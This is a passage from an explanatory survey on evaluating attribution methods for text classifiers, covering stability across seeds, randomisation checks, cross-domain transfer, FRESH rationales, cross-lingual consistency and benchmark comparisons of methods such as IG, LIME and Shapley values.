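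This measure correlates each model's explanation with the average of all the others, which gives higher values than comparing models in pairs. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation ρ, the correlation between one explanation and the average of many others approaches √ρ. A value of 0.7 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models.

Loncour and colleagues found a larger difference in stability between two real tasks. Explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for separating French news reports from opinion pieces. The researchers suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the two tasks also differed in language and text length.

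Redundant words are a likely cause of such differences. In the earlier example, *great* and *liked* always appear together in the reviews, so a model trained with one seed may rely on *great* and a model trained with another may rely on *liked*. If both models received the same word ranking, it would misrepresent at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) develops this conflict between faithfulness and stability into a theorem about correlated features. It also reports that 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had an unstable order across five fine-tuning seeds on SST-2. That result used attention-based scores, and the paper calls it preliminary.

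### Replacing what the model has learned with random numbers

A trained model and one with random weights should get different explanations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test saliency maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They progressively replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer, and compared the new maps with the original. In a separate check, they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation.

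The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the results. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed considerably, but those from gradient × input kept the outline of the object in the picture. Guided Backpropagation, which alters gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map even after the whole model had been randomised.

These conclusions do not carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with BERT on SST-2 in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. Randomising only the final classification layer brought the typical similarity between old and new IG scores close to zero. They attribute the outline in images to the multiplication by the input, which copies the picture into the map whatever the model has learned. Embeddings have no such visible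 structure, and adding up the 768 components of each token largely cancels the effect. They tested only about ten texts.

Zafar and colleagues' comparison with an untrained model seems to contradict this, since the IG lists still had an average index of 0.50. But their "untrained" model kept the encoder and had random weights only in its classification layers. They also reduced each token's gradient to its L2 norm, which has no sign. If the random weights were exactly the reverse of the trained ones, every signed score would change sign, but the L2 norms would be identical. A token that strongly affects the encoder's output will also affect the output of most random classification layers, though in unpredictable directions. KernelSHAP gives signed scores, which may be why its index fell to 0.29.

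They also count it as a failure that the methods usually beat random scores on the untrained models too. For BERT on SST-2, the label changed after 26% of the tokens were replaced in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. But a model with random weights still computes an output, and a faithful method should explain that output too. The result does show that a good erasure score isn't evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

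Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence. Scores drawn at random would pass easily, since they change every time.

### Did the method fail, or did the model change its reasons?

In all these experiments, a changed explanation may still be faithful, because the model may use different words after an edit. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Sinha and colleagues' work in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time in a two-class task.

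Suppose a linear classifier adds up word weights and labels a review negative when the total is negative. The weights, which are also the correct attributions, are *tedious* −3, *film* −0.2, *exasperating* −0.5 and *flick* −1. *Tedious film* totals −3.2, mostly because of *tedious*. Rewording it as *exasperating flick* changes the total to −1.5, mostly because of *flick*. The label is still negative, but the noun now matters more than the adjective, and both explanations are correct.

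In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, the explanation may have changed because the model treated the two texts differently. Replacing *a sometimes tedious film* with *a occasionally exasperating flick* lowered DistilBERT's confidence in "negative" from 0.98 to 0.57. On average, four word swaps lowered its confidence on SST-2 from 0.97 to 0.82. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98, yet its explanations changed about as much. That is better evidence against the method, but not proof, because a model can weight words differently and still reach the same total. If *exasperating* had a weight of −1 and *flick* one of −2.2, both phrases would total −3.2 and the ranking would still reverse.

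Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. One of their measures, relative output stability, is

max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where z stands for the logits and the division inside the first norm is word by word. Higher values mean less stability. Another version, relative representation stability, replaces the change in the logits with the relative change in the vectors inside the network. This can reveal a model that reached the same output by a different route. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) discusses the same weakness of measures that look only at the input.

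In tests on tables of credit, bail and income data, SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven methods by the measures that use internal vectors or logits. There were no tests on text, where unimportant words could dominate the result because these measures divide the change in each word's score by the original score. A change from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as 1,000%, while a change from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as only 50%. Rank correlation among the highest-scored words would be a safer way to measure how much the explanation changes.

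For a single edit, the following rule combines these ideas:

1. **Measure the noise.** Explain the unchanged text twice. If the edit changes the scores no more than the second run does, sampling noise is enough to explain the difference.
2. **Measure the change in the model.** Record how far the edit moves the logits and an internal vector, such as the final one at [CLS]. For scale, compare this with an edit that should matter, such as *dull* to *superb*.
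3. **If the scores changed but the logits and the vector barely moved,** count the change against the method.
4. **If either moved substantially,** draw no conclusion yet. Delete the disputed word from both versions and run the classifier again. If its effect changed in the same way as its score, the explanation followed the model.

No study has established a cut-off for "barely". The deletion in step 4 suits occlusion better than Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many contexts, so the check for Shapley values should delete the word from several partly masked copies of the text. Plain gradients need some care at step 3, because a function can have similar values but very different slopes at two nearby points. The scores may then be correct slopes but a poor guide to what each word contributed.

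The rule also works for two models trained from different seeds. Separately trained models may arrange the same information differently in their internal vectors, so it is safer to compare their logits on the full text and on masked copies. If the logits are similar in every case but the explanations differ, the attribution method is probably at fault. Stable attributions can still be deliberately deceptive, since people can train models to produce misleading ones.

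### Averaging and significance tests

Averaging the scores over several slightly altered texts makes them less dependent on the exact wording. Averaging over models trained with different seeds changes what the scores explain. For IG and Shapley values, the average over five models equals the explanation for a combined classifier that averages their logits. This is useful if the developer deploys all five together, but if only one is in use, the average may assign importance to words that don't affect that model's output.

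Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, add a significance test to averaging over altered inputs. Their method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), works with any attribution method that gives scores between 0 and 1:

1. Make N altered copies of the text. In their experiments, each word had a 50% chance of being swapped for a synonym.
2. Explain every copy, which gives N scores for each word position.
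3. Choose a threshold h and count how many of a word's scores exceed it.
4. Call the word significantly important if the count is too high to be chance.

If a word's median score were h or lower, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding h, as with a coin toss. The probability of k or more scores above h is then at most

Σᵢ C(N, i) / 2ᴺ, for i = k, …, N.

With ten copies, this probability is 5.5% for at least eight scores above the threshold and 1.1% for at least nine. A word therefore needs at least nine of its ten scores above the threshold to pass at the usual 5% level. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so a few extreme scores can't distort it.

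MeTFA can also produce a smoothed heat map. It sorts each word's scores, calculates a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it. With ten copies, the published formula keeps the second-lowest through the eighth-lowest score. On a dataset of toxic comments, smoothing reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.180 to 0.089, and the smoothed explanations did better in erasure tests.

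Most of MeTFA's benefit probably comes from averaging over noisy copies rather than from its statistical test. With 50 noisy copies of each image, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation of gradient explanations to about a quarter of its original value, but this was only about 10% lower than with plain averaging over the same copies. On unaltered images, smoothing made the explanations from two of three methods slightly less faithful, as measured by a deletion and insertion test. The text experiments used an LSTM and an explanation method designed for recurrent networks, so MeTFA's effect on BERT is unknown. Explaining ten copies also takes ten times as long as explaining one.

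Gan and colleagues did not require the altered texts to keep their label. Swapping half the words can change a text's meaning, and the smoothed scores then describe a group of related texts more than the one the user asked about. Suppose a word scores 0.9 in six copies and 0.1 in the other four because the model relies on it only in some wordings. The smoothed score is about 0.56, which is wrong for every copy. The confidence interval, from 0.1 to 0.9, would show the user this variation, but a heat map of the smoothed scores alone would not.

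## Do explanations carry over to other domains and related tasks?

A company might train a classifier on film reviews and later use it on restaurant reviews, or choose an attribution method because it did well in someone else's experiment. Both decisions assume that explanations carry over to new settings, which can mean three different things:

- A classifier's explanations stay faithful on kinds of text that it was not trained on.
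- The most faithful attribution method on one task is also the most faithful on another task, with another classifier.
- The words selected with the help of one classifier are enough for another classifier to predict the label.

One of these can hold without the others. For example, a method might explain a film-review classifier well on any text but explain a news classifier badly.

### The same classifier on new kinds of text

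Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT-base on six datasets of reviews. One group consisted of SST, IMDB and Yelp, and the other of Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. They tested each classifier on its own dataset and on the other two in its group, which gave 18 combinations. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. These are the comprehensiveness scores for the classifier trained on Yelp:

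| | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Random attribution | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DeepLift seems to improve outside the classifier's training domain, but random scores improve by the same amount, so its lead over them does not change. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 96.9 on Yelp to 86.8 on SST and 88.6 on IMDB.

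Averaging the published comprehensiveness scores gives a similar result for all five methods. The comparison is balanced because each dataset appears once as familiar text and twice as unfamiliar text.

| | Familiar text | Lead over random | Unfamiliar text | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Plain attention | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
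| IG | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Random attribution | 0.18 | | 0.22 | |

The way the score is calculated may explain part of the rise. Like Carton and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras divide each drop in probability by the gap between the probabilities for the full text and an empty input. If the classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 and an empty input 0.50, a drop of 0.09 scores 0.09/0.45 = 0.20. If it is less sure of an unfamiliar review, at 0.80, the same drop scores 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. They recommend trusting a method on new text only if it beats random attribution there. This is a sensible minimum, although the highest score any ranking could reach also varies from text to text.

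Gradient-scaled attention ranked first in all 18 combinations on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its heat maps can change with the training domain without becoming less faithful. For the pantry review *Delicious and at a good price. would recommend*, the classifier trained on pantry reviews relied mostly on *delicious*, while the two trained on music products relied on more general words, such as *good* and *would recommend*. Since *delicious* is rare in guitar reviews, all three maps may be correct.

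Text also changes over time. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight methods on six tasks, using texts from a different period than the training data. Faithfulness rose for some methods and fell for others, and an attention-based method was again the most stable.

### Can training make explanations travel better?

In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a training method called REGEX. It penalises sharp changes in the classifier's output when the embeddings change slightly. It also masks the tokens with the lowest IG scores and pushes the attention weights towards the IG scores. Training with REGEX takes about twice as long.

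They report that explanations scored higher on familiar text than on unfamiliar text, except for Yelp, which partly contradicts the earlier finding. Their figures are more mixed. For the classifier trained on SST, the sufficiency of gradient-scaled attention (higher is better in both studies) fell from 0.68 on SST to 0.54 on IMDB, consistent with their claim. But its comprehensiveness rose from 0.56 to 0.75, while that of random attribution fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions for the same classifier, neither study supports a general rule about whether explanations score higher or lower on unfamiliar text.

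REGEX raised most scores, but it did not always increase the margin over random attribution. On pantry reviews, sufficiency rose from 0.36 to 0.56 for plain attention and from 0.25 to 0.55 for random attribution, so the margin shrank from 0.11 to 0.01. DeepLift improved on these reviews, from 0.06 below random attribution to 0.27 above it.

### A cross-domain study without transfer

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compared SHAP with last-layer attention on IMDB and on Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. Masking the five tokens that SHAP scored highest changed BERT's confidence by 42.7 points on IMDB and 33.8 on the hate-speech posts. Masking the five that attention scored highest changed it by 28.4 and 21.3. SHAP also produced larger changes than attention for RoBERTa, DistilBERT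 and DeBERTa.

Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned a separate classifier on each dataset, so their study does not show what happens when a classifier moves to a new domain. It also has no random attribution for comparison, and five tokens are about a quarter of an average post but only 2% of an average review. The lower scores on hate speech therefore can't be explained by a change of domain.

A more basic problem with the hate-speech results is that the reported figures are inconsistent. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so a program that always answered "not hate" would be 94.2% accurate. The best of the four classifiers, DeBERTa, reached 91.3%. With so few hateful posts, that accuracy limits the average F1 over the two classes to about 0.76, yet the study reports 0.898. At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe something else.

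Firmawan and Darnoto also used 50 neutral sentences, such as *This situation seems difficult to understand*, to measure how consistent the explanations were across domains. They define consistency as the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings, but report separate values for SHAP (0.61 for BERT) and attention (0.44). The values may compare the two classifiers' rankings under each method. If so, a low correlation is not a fault, because classifying sentiment and classifying hate speech can depend on different words.

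### Does the best method on one task win on the next?

The ranking below first place varied widely between datasets, even within the Amazon reviews. For classifiers tested on the product category they were trained on, DeepLift tied for second place on musical instruments, with a comprehensiveness of 0.29, but came last on pantry goods, with 0.15, below random attribution at 0.20. Plain attention was second on pantry goods, with 0.31, but no better than random on instruments.

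Changing only the training can also change how the methods rank. With REGEX, DeepLift rose from last to first on pantry goods, slightly ahead of gradient-scaled attention (0.52 against 0.50). The strong results for gradient-scaled attention also conflict with its very low score in Han, Lee and Lee's tests, though that score may have come from a reversed sign. Results varied between tasks in earlier tests too. In Recursive ROAR, IG was the best of three methods on reviews and the worst on artificial stories, and several methods' success at finding planted words depended on the dataset.

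Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention with a gradient-based method on seven text-generating models and four classification tasks. They kept the top 20% of tokens and counted how often these preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size, so 50% is chance. When they deleted the remaining tokens, attention beat the gradient in 25 of 28 model-task combinations, which is a fairly stable order, but the size of the lead varied widely. On e-SNLI, attention scored 64.0% and the gradient 29.5% for GPT-2, while for Llama 3.1 the gradient led by 97.2% to 85.2%.

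The ranking of methods could also depend on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beat the gradient when they deleted words, with 86.4% against 83.7%. When they filled the gaps with words from other texts, attention fell to 42.6% and the gradient stayed at 83.4%. A method's rank can therefore change even when the model, domain and task stay the same.

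Even a closely related model can give different results. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* tested five methods on 15 tasks in five languages. These are the average comprehensiveness scores for two of the languages, relative to random attribution at 1:

| | Single-language model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 1.53 | 1.60 |
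| BERT, French | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| RoBERTa, English | 1.59 | 1.21 |
| RoBERTa, French | 1.51 | 1.06 |

Switching from English BERT to its multilingual version improved the explanations slightly, while the same switch with RoBERTa removed most of their advantage over random. IG was affected more than the other methods. The study suggests that the tokenizers may be responsible, because some multilingual vocabularies split words into more pieces. But multilingual RoBERTa also has more than twice as many parameters as the English version and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

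### How many tasks would a general claim need?

Suppose a method ranks first on a share q of all the tasks someone cares about. The chance that it ranks first on all T tasks in a random sample is then q^T. To claim that the method wins on more than 90% of tasks, a study needs a result that would be unlikely if the method won on exactly 90%. At the usual 5% level, this means 0.9^T < 0.05, which requires at least 29 tasks with no losses. With one loss, the study needs at least 46 tasks.

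| Claim: the method ranks first on … | Tasks needed if it never loses | Tasks needed if it loses once |
|---|---|---|
| more than 50% of tasks | 5 | 8 |
| more than 80% of tasks | 14 | 22 |
| more than 90% of tasks | 29 | 46 |

The 18 wins of gradient-scaled attention come from only six classifiers and six datasets, so they do not count as 18 separate tasks. Six wins out of six would rule out only win rates below about 61%, and only for tasks like these, which all involve judging sentiment in English reviews. Even the 16 datasets that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used for masked fine-tuning would be too few to support the 90% claim. Recommending one method for text classifiers in general would also require testing it across different models, languages and text lengths.

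### Training a new classifier on the selected words

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the question of whether a heat map is faithful by building a classifier that never sees the other words. Their procedure, FRESH, has three parts:

1. A support model learns to classify the full texts, and any attribution method scores its tokens.
2. An extractor keeps a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scored words or the continuous passage with the highest total score.
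3. A new classifier learns to predict the labels from these excerpts alone, and reads only excerpts when in use.

These are the F1 scores when the extractor kept the highest-scored words. Evidence Inference contains reports of medical trials, and MultiRC contains reading-comprehension questions.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Chosen by attention | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
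| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| AG-News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Short texts lose the most, since 20% of an average SST sentence is only three or four words. The better selection method also depends on the task. Attention did much better than the gradient on SST, but the gradient did better on MultiRC.

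The excerpt is a faithful explanation of the new classifier only in the sense that no other words could have influenced its output. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how the classifier used those words or why the extractor chose them. The guarantee also does not cover the support model. If a bank already uses a classifier and trains a second one with FRESH, the excerpts explain only the second one's decisions.

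A high F1 score can also overstate how informative the selected words are, because the support model processes the whole text and can encode its prediction in its selection. For example, if it highlighted *the* in every positive review and *a* in every negative one, the new classifier could predict every label from the articles, although they carry no information about the film. The same kind of leak can affect ROAR, but here it makes a method look better.

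How accurately people can label an excerpt gives some indication of how much information it contains. On Movie Reviews, people who read FRESH's continuous passages guessed the label correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69% and 65%. Much of the information was therefore available in almost any passage. Jain and colleagues used 100 texts per task, so the difference on MultiRC could easily be chance.

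Chrysostomou and Aletras tested FRESH on datasets it wasn't trained on. With words chosen by gradient-scaled attention, the classifier trained on SST scored 81.8 on IMDB and 88.1 on Yelp, close to the 84.3 and 87.9 of an ordinary classifier. The one trained on Yelp scored only 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 for an ordinary classifier, possibly because it had learned from about 15 words per review and received only three or four from each SST sentence.

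In five of the 12 combinations with unfamiliar text, FRESH with its two best methods did not differ significantly from the ordinary classifier. HardKuma, which trains the extractor and the classifier together, did not differ significantly from its own full-text version in nine. However, two classifiers can both be bad even when they don't differ significantly. In one of those nine combinations, with training on IMDB and testing on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text version scored 41.0.

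Attribution methods that did well in FRESH often did not do well in erasure tests, and vice versa. On pantry reviews, DeepLift was worse than random attribution on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet a classifier trained on the words it selected scored 67.2, almost as high as the best method (67.3). IG beat random attribution on both measures, but a classifier trained on its words scored only 48.7. An erasure test measures how the original classifier reacts to missing words, while FRESH measures what a new classifier can learn from the words that remain. Zhao and colleagues also found conflicts between the two tests.

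Chrysostomou and Aletras found a significant correlation between the two kinds of result in only four cases. But there were only five methods to rank in each case, so even a strong correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

They also compared each method's word rankings for the same text across classifiers trained on different datasets. IG and gradient × input gave similar rankings for both classifiers, whereas DeepLift's rankings had little or no correlation. Because DeepLift did well in FRESH, they took this as a sign that it depended less on accidental patterns in the training data. But random attribution also produced almost no correlation, so low correlation alone doesn't show that a method is better. IG's high correlation may equally reflect something both classifiers retained from pre-training.

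Reusing an explanation unchanged is riskier than training a new classifier on it. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied card-fraud data rather than text and found that a model's old explanations remained relevant to the retrained model but were consistently less faithful than new ones.

### The same sentence in two languages

A multilingual classifier can read a sentence and its translation, which makes it possible to test explanations on natural text with no words removed. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa to judge English sentence pairs, with labels like those of e-SNLI. They then compared explanations across languages:

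1. Score the words of an English text and of its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French.
2. Use an alignment program to match the words. For example, it matches *8pm* with the German *20 Uhr*.
3. Add up the scores of all foreign words matched to the same English word, so *8pm* receives the scores of *20* and *Uhr*.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the original English scores, and average it over texts and languages.

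The methods differed far more on this test than on comprehensiveness, which Zaman and Belinkov measured on the English texts:

| | Correlation across languages | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.315 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.311 |
| IG, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.310 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.316 |
| Shapley values | 0.23 | 0.291 |
| IG, mean | 0.19 | 0.304 |
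| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.06 | 0.295 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.297 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that erasure tests can't properly distinguish the methods, because the unfamiliar texts these tests create add too much noise. They recommend gradient × input with the L2 norm as the most faithful method.

The second row of the table casts doubt on that recommendation. Layer activation uses only the size of a token's vector inside the network, so it gives the same scores for "contradiction" as for any other label. It can't explain why the classifier chose one label over another, yet it scored almost as high as the top method. A score that ranked nouns and verbs above words like *the* would probably do well too, because translation preserves that difference. All the methods that scored above 0.5 ignore the sign of a word's influence, and all those below 0.25 keep it.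 The test may therefore partly reward methods for identifying prominent words in any language, regardless of how the classifier uses those words.

It also assumes that the classifier makes its decisions the same way in each language. Zaman and Belinkov checked that translations have similar vectors inside the model, but similar vectors do not guarantee that corresponding words decided the label. The French for *Nobody wants to go to this party* is *Personne ne veut aller à cette fête*, where both *personne* and *ne* mark negation. A classifier that relied on *nobody* in English could rely mainly on *ne* in French. If the alignment program left *ne* unmatched, two correct explanations would appear to disagree.

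The results by language suggest that the assumption often fails. Averaged over all methods, the correlation with English was 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages, on which the classifiers were 73 to 77% accurate. It was only 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai, and accuracy on these three languages was 58 to 63%. If a classifier misclassifies a translation, a faithful explanation should differ from the English one. But accuracy does not fully explain the differences, because Thai had the lowest correlation without having the lowest accuracy. Thai is written without spaces between words, which may make the alignment harder.

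A fairer version of the test would include only pairs where the classifier gives both texts the same label with similar logits. It would also mask the matched words in both languages and check that the output changes by a similar amount. Large differences between the attribution scores would then be better evidence against the attribution method.

Comparing separate datasets in different languages is even less reliable, because the texts differ as well as the language. When Basu and Chakraborty explained GPT-2's predictions on native reviews, attention beat random selections 52.4% of the time in German and only 15.8% in French. On translations of the same 200 English sentences, attention beat random selections slightly more often in French (37.6%) than in German (34.1%).

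## Which method does best in direct comparisons, and at what cost?

Atanasova and colleagues ran what is still one of the broadest comparisons of attribution methods for text. For each of three tasks (e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and tweet sentiment), they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, with five seeds each. They then compared LIME, occlusion, sampled Shapley values, three gradient methods and random scores on five properties.

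### Five properties and their average

- **Agreement with people.** Rank the tokens by score. At each token that annotators marked, calculate the share of marked tokens so far, then average these shares. If people marked *superbly* and *acted*, and a method ranks them first and third, the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.
- **Confidence indication.** Subtract each token's scores for the other classes from its score for the predicted class. A logistic regression then predicts the classifier's confidence from these differences, and a small average error is good.
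- **Faithfulness.** Mask 0, 10, 20, … 100% of the tokens, highest-scored first, and measure the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score. Lower is better, although the published formula measures the fall in performance, for which higher would be better.
- **Consistency between models.** Take pairs of models, some trained and some with random weights. The more their internal activations for a text differ, the more their explanations should differ. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the two differences.
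- **Consistency between texts.** Do the same for pairs of texts with a single model.

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five measures to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. These are the averages for BERT, next to the original faithfulness figures:

| | Average (higher is better): e-SNLI | Reviews | Tweets | Faithfulness (lower is better): e-SNLI | Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
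| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

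A gradient method had the highest average in seven of the nine combinations of task and model, and LIME had the highest in the other two. On e-SNLI, LIME comes first although gradient × input is more faithful and agrees better with people (0.624 against 0.465). LIME's advantage comes from predicting confidence and from consistency between models, where its correlation was 0.519 against 0.311. Someone who wants to know which words the classifier used has little reason to give those two properties as much weight as faithfulness, but the average does.

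The average also puts random scores above occlusion on Movie Reviews, by 0.517 to 0.323. Random scores had nearly the best faithfulness there and the second-best consistency between texts, with a correlation of 0.127. They can't reflect similarity between two reviews, so that correlation probably comes from another factor affecting both differences, such as length.

No method clearly beat random scores on faithfulness for these reviews. The best one led by 0.2 points, but its results varied by about 9 points between seeds. Occlusion was 20 points worse than random. A method that found nothing would match random scores, so occlusion may have had a faulty setting. It replaced tokens with "the value zero", which is [PAD] if it refers to the token ID, whereas the faithfulness test inserted a mask token. The faithfulness figure for Shapley values on e-SNLI is also suspicious, because both it and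 its standard deviation match those for random scores to two decimals.

### One name, two calculations

The mean gradient did badly at finding planted words in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, but about as well as the L2 norm in this comparison. The results for guided backpropagation suggest why. That method changes gradients only where they pass through ReLU functions. The standard BERT has none, so the method should give the same scores as the plain gradient.

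With the L2 norm, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have the same agreement with people on e-SNLI, 0.615. With the mean, the plain gradient gets 0.614 and guided backpropagation 0.340. Identical gradients can have such different means only if the software took absolute values in one case. Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, does this by default for the plain gradient but not for guided backpropagation. The "mean gradient" here is therefore probably the L1 norm divided by 768, and the row for guided backpropagation contains the signed mean that Bastings and colleagues tested. That row's averages of 0.468, 0.236 and 0.287 are poor too, so the two studies probably agree after all.

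### Tests that resemble the method

Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion on two published tests. One checks whether removing the top word changes the label, and the other correlates a method's word scores with the effects of removing each word separately. On the second test, with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, occlusion scored 1.000, LIME 0.527, IG 0.369 and the gradient 0.162. Occlusion's perfect score shows only that the test repeats its calculation. Zhou and Shah add that a test can be designed to make any method win, for example by measuring how far other explanations are from LIME's.

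Removing several words weakens the resemblance but doesn't eliminate it. Ju and colleagues compared three methods for BERT on SST-2: occlusion by deletion, input marginalisation (which averages over BERT's suggested replacements) and HEDGE. HEDGE repeatedly splits a text where the words interact least, and scores each piece by replacing everything else with [PAD]. They altered the text in three ways and measured the average drop in probability (AOPC) for each. For the last column, they replaced the unimportant words instead of the important ones. Higher is better in every column.

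| | Words deleted | BERT's suggestions inserted | Unimportant words replaced with [PAD] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method ranks first when the test alters text the same way the method does. A new method's win in a single test, with a replacement its developers chose, is therefore weak evidence. Leading under several kinds of replacement is stronger evidence than leading only under the method's own, so Ju and colleagues are too strict in concluding that such tests should not rank methods at all.

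The comparison in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Simons, 2023) is circular in a more direct way. Simons explained a fact-checking model made of two BERT networks. The first selects relevant words and replaces the others with full stops, and the second classifies the resulting text. The selected words served as the answer key, and IG matched them better than LIME and KernelSHAP did. But IG was applied only to the second network, whose input already showed which words had been selected.

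LIME and KernelSHAP also had only 300 altered copies per text. For a text close to the model's 512-token limit, that could be fewer than the number of scores they had to estimate. Simons suggests that they needed more copies.

### How often are the measures right?

Even measures that look alike can prefer different explanations. To find out which to trust, Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a measure F as

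D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v).

Since nobody knows which real explanation is more faithful, they took u from an attribution method and v at random. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of dataset and model, and averaged the results over SST, IMDB and AG-News:

| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | CNN | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
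| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation of scores with the output as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Label change after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last figure is low because removing one token rarely changes the label, so most pairs are ties. Comprehensiveness is the best measure for BERT, but in almost a quarter of cases it does not score the real explanation higher than the random one. Two real methods usually differ less from each other than a real method does from a random one, so a comparison on a single text is weak evidence that one method is better.

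Averaging over many texts makes a comparison more reliable. If the better of two methods wins on 60% of texts, it needs about 65 independent texts to have a 95% chance of winning on the majority. More texts don't correct a test that is biased towards one method.

Even a measure with high diagnosticity has to alter the text. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, a model is unlikely to reason about a text with whole tokens removed as it does about the original, so the results may mislead. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses the assumption that a real explanation is better than a random one. It edits models to control the facts behind their answers, then checks whether measures prefer explanations that match the edit. The explanations it tests are written in ordinary language.

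### What agreement with people shows

How well random scores agree with human annotations depends heavily on how many words people mark. Annotators marked about half the words in the tweets that Atanasova and colleagues used, but only 7% of the words in the film reviews. Random scores therefore reached an agreement of 0.573 on tweets and 0.079 on reviews. The best results for BERT were 0.774 on tweets and 0.193 on reviews.

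Attribution methods don't use the human highlights, so high agreement with them gives some information about the model. On e-SNLI, the L2 norm of gradient × input scored 0.624 for the trained BERT and 0.254 for a BERT with random weights, so training evidently brought the words the method highlights closer to those people choose. For the LSTM on Movie Reviews, the scores were 0.110 and 0.107, so the small agreement there gives almost no information about what the model learned.

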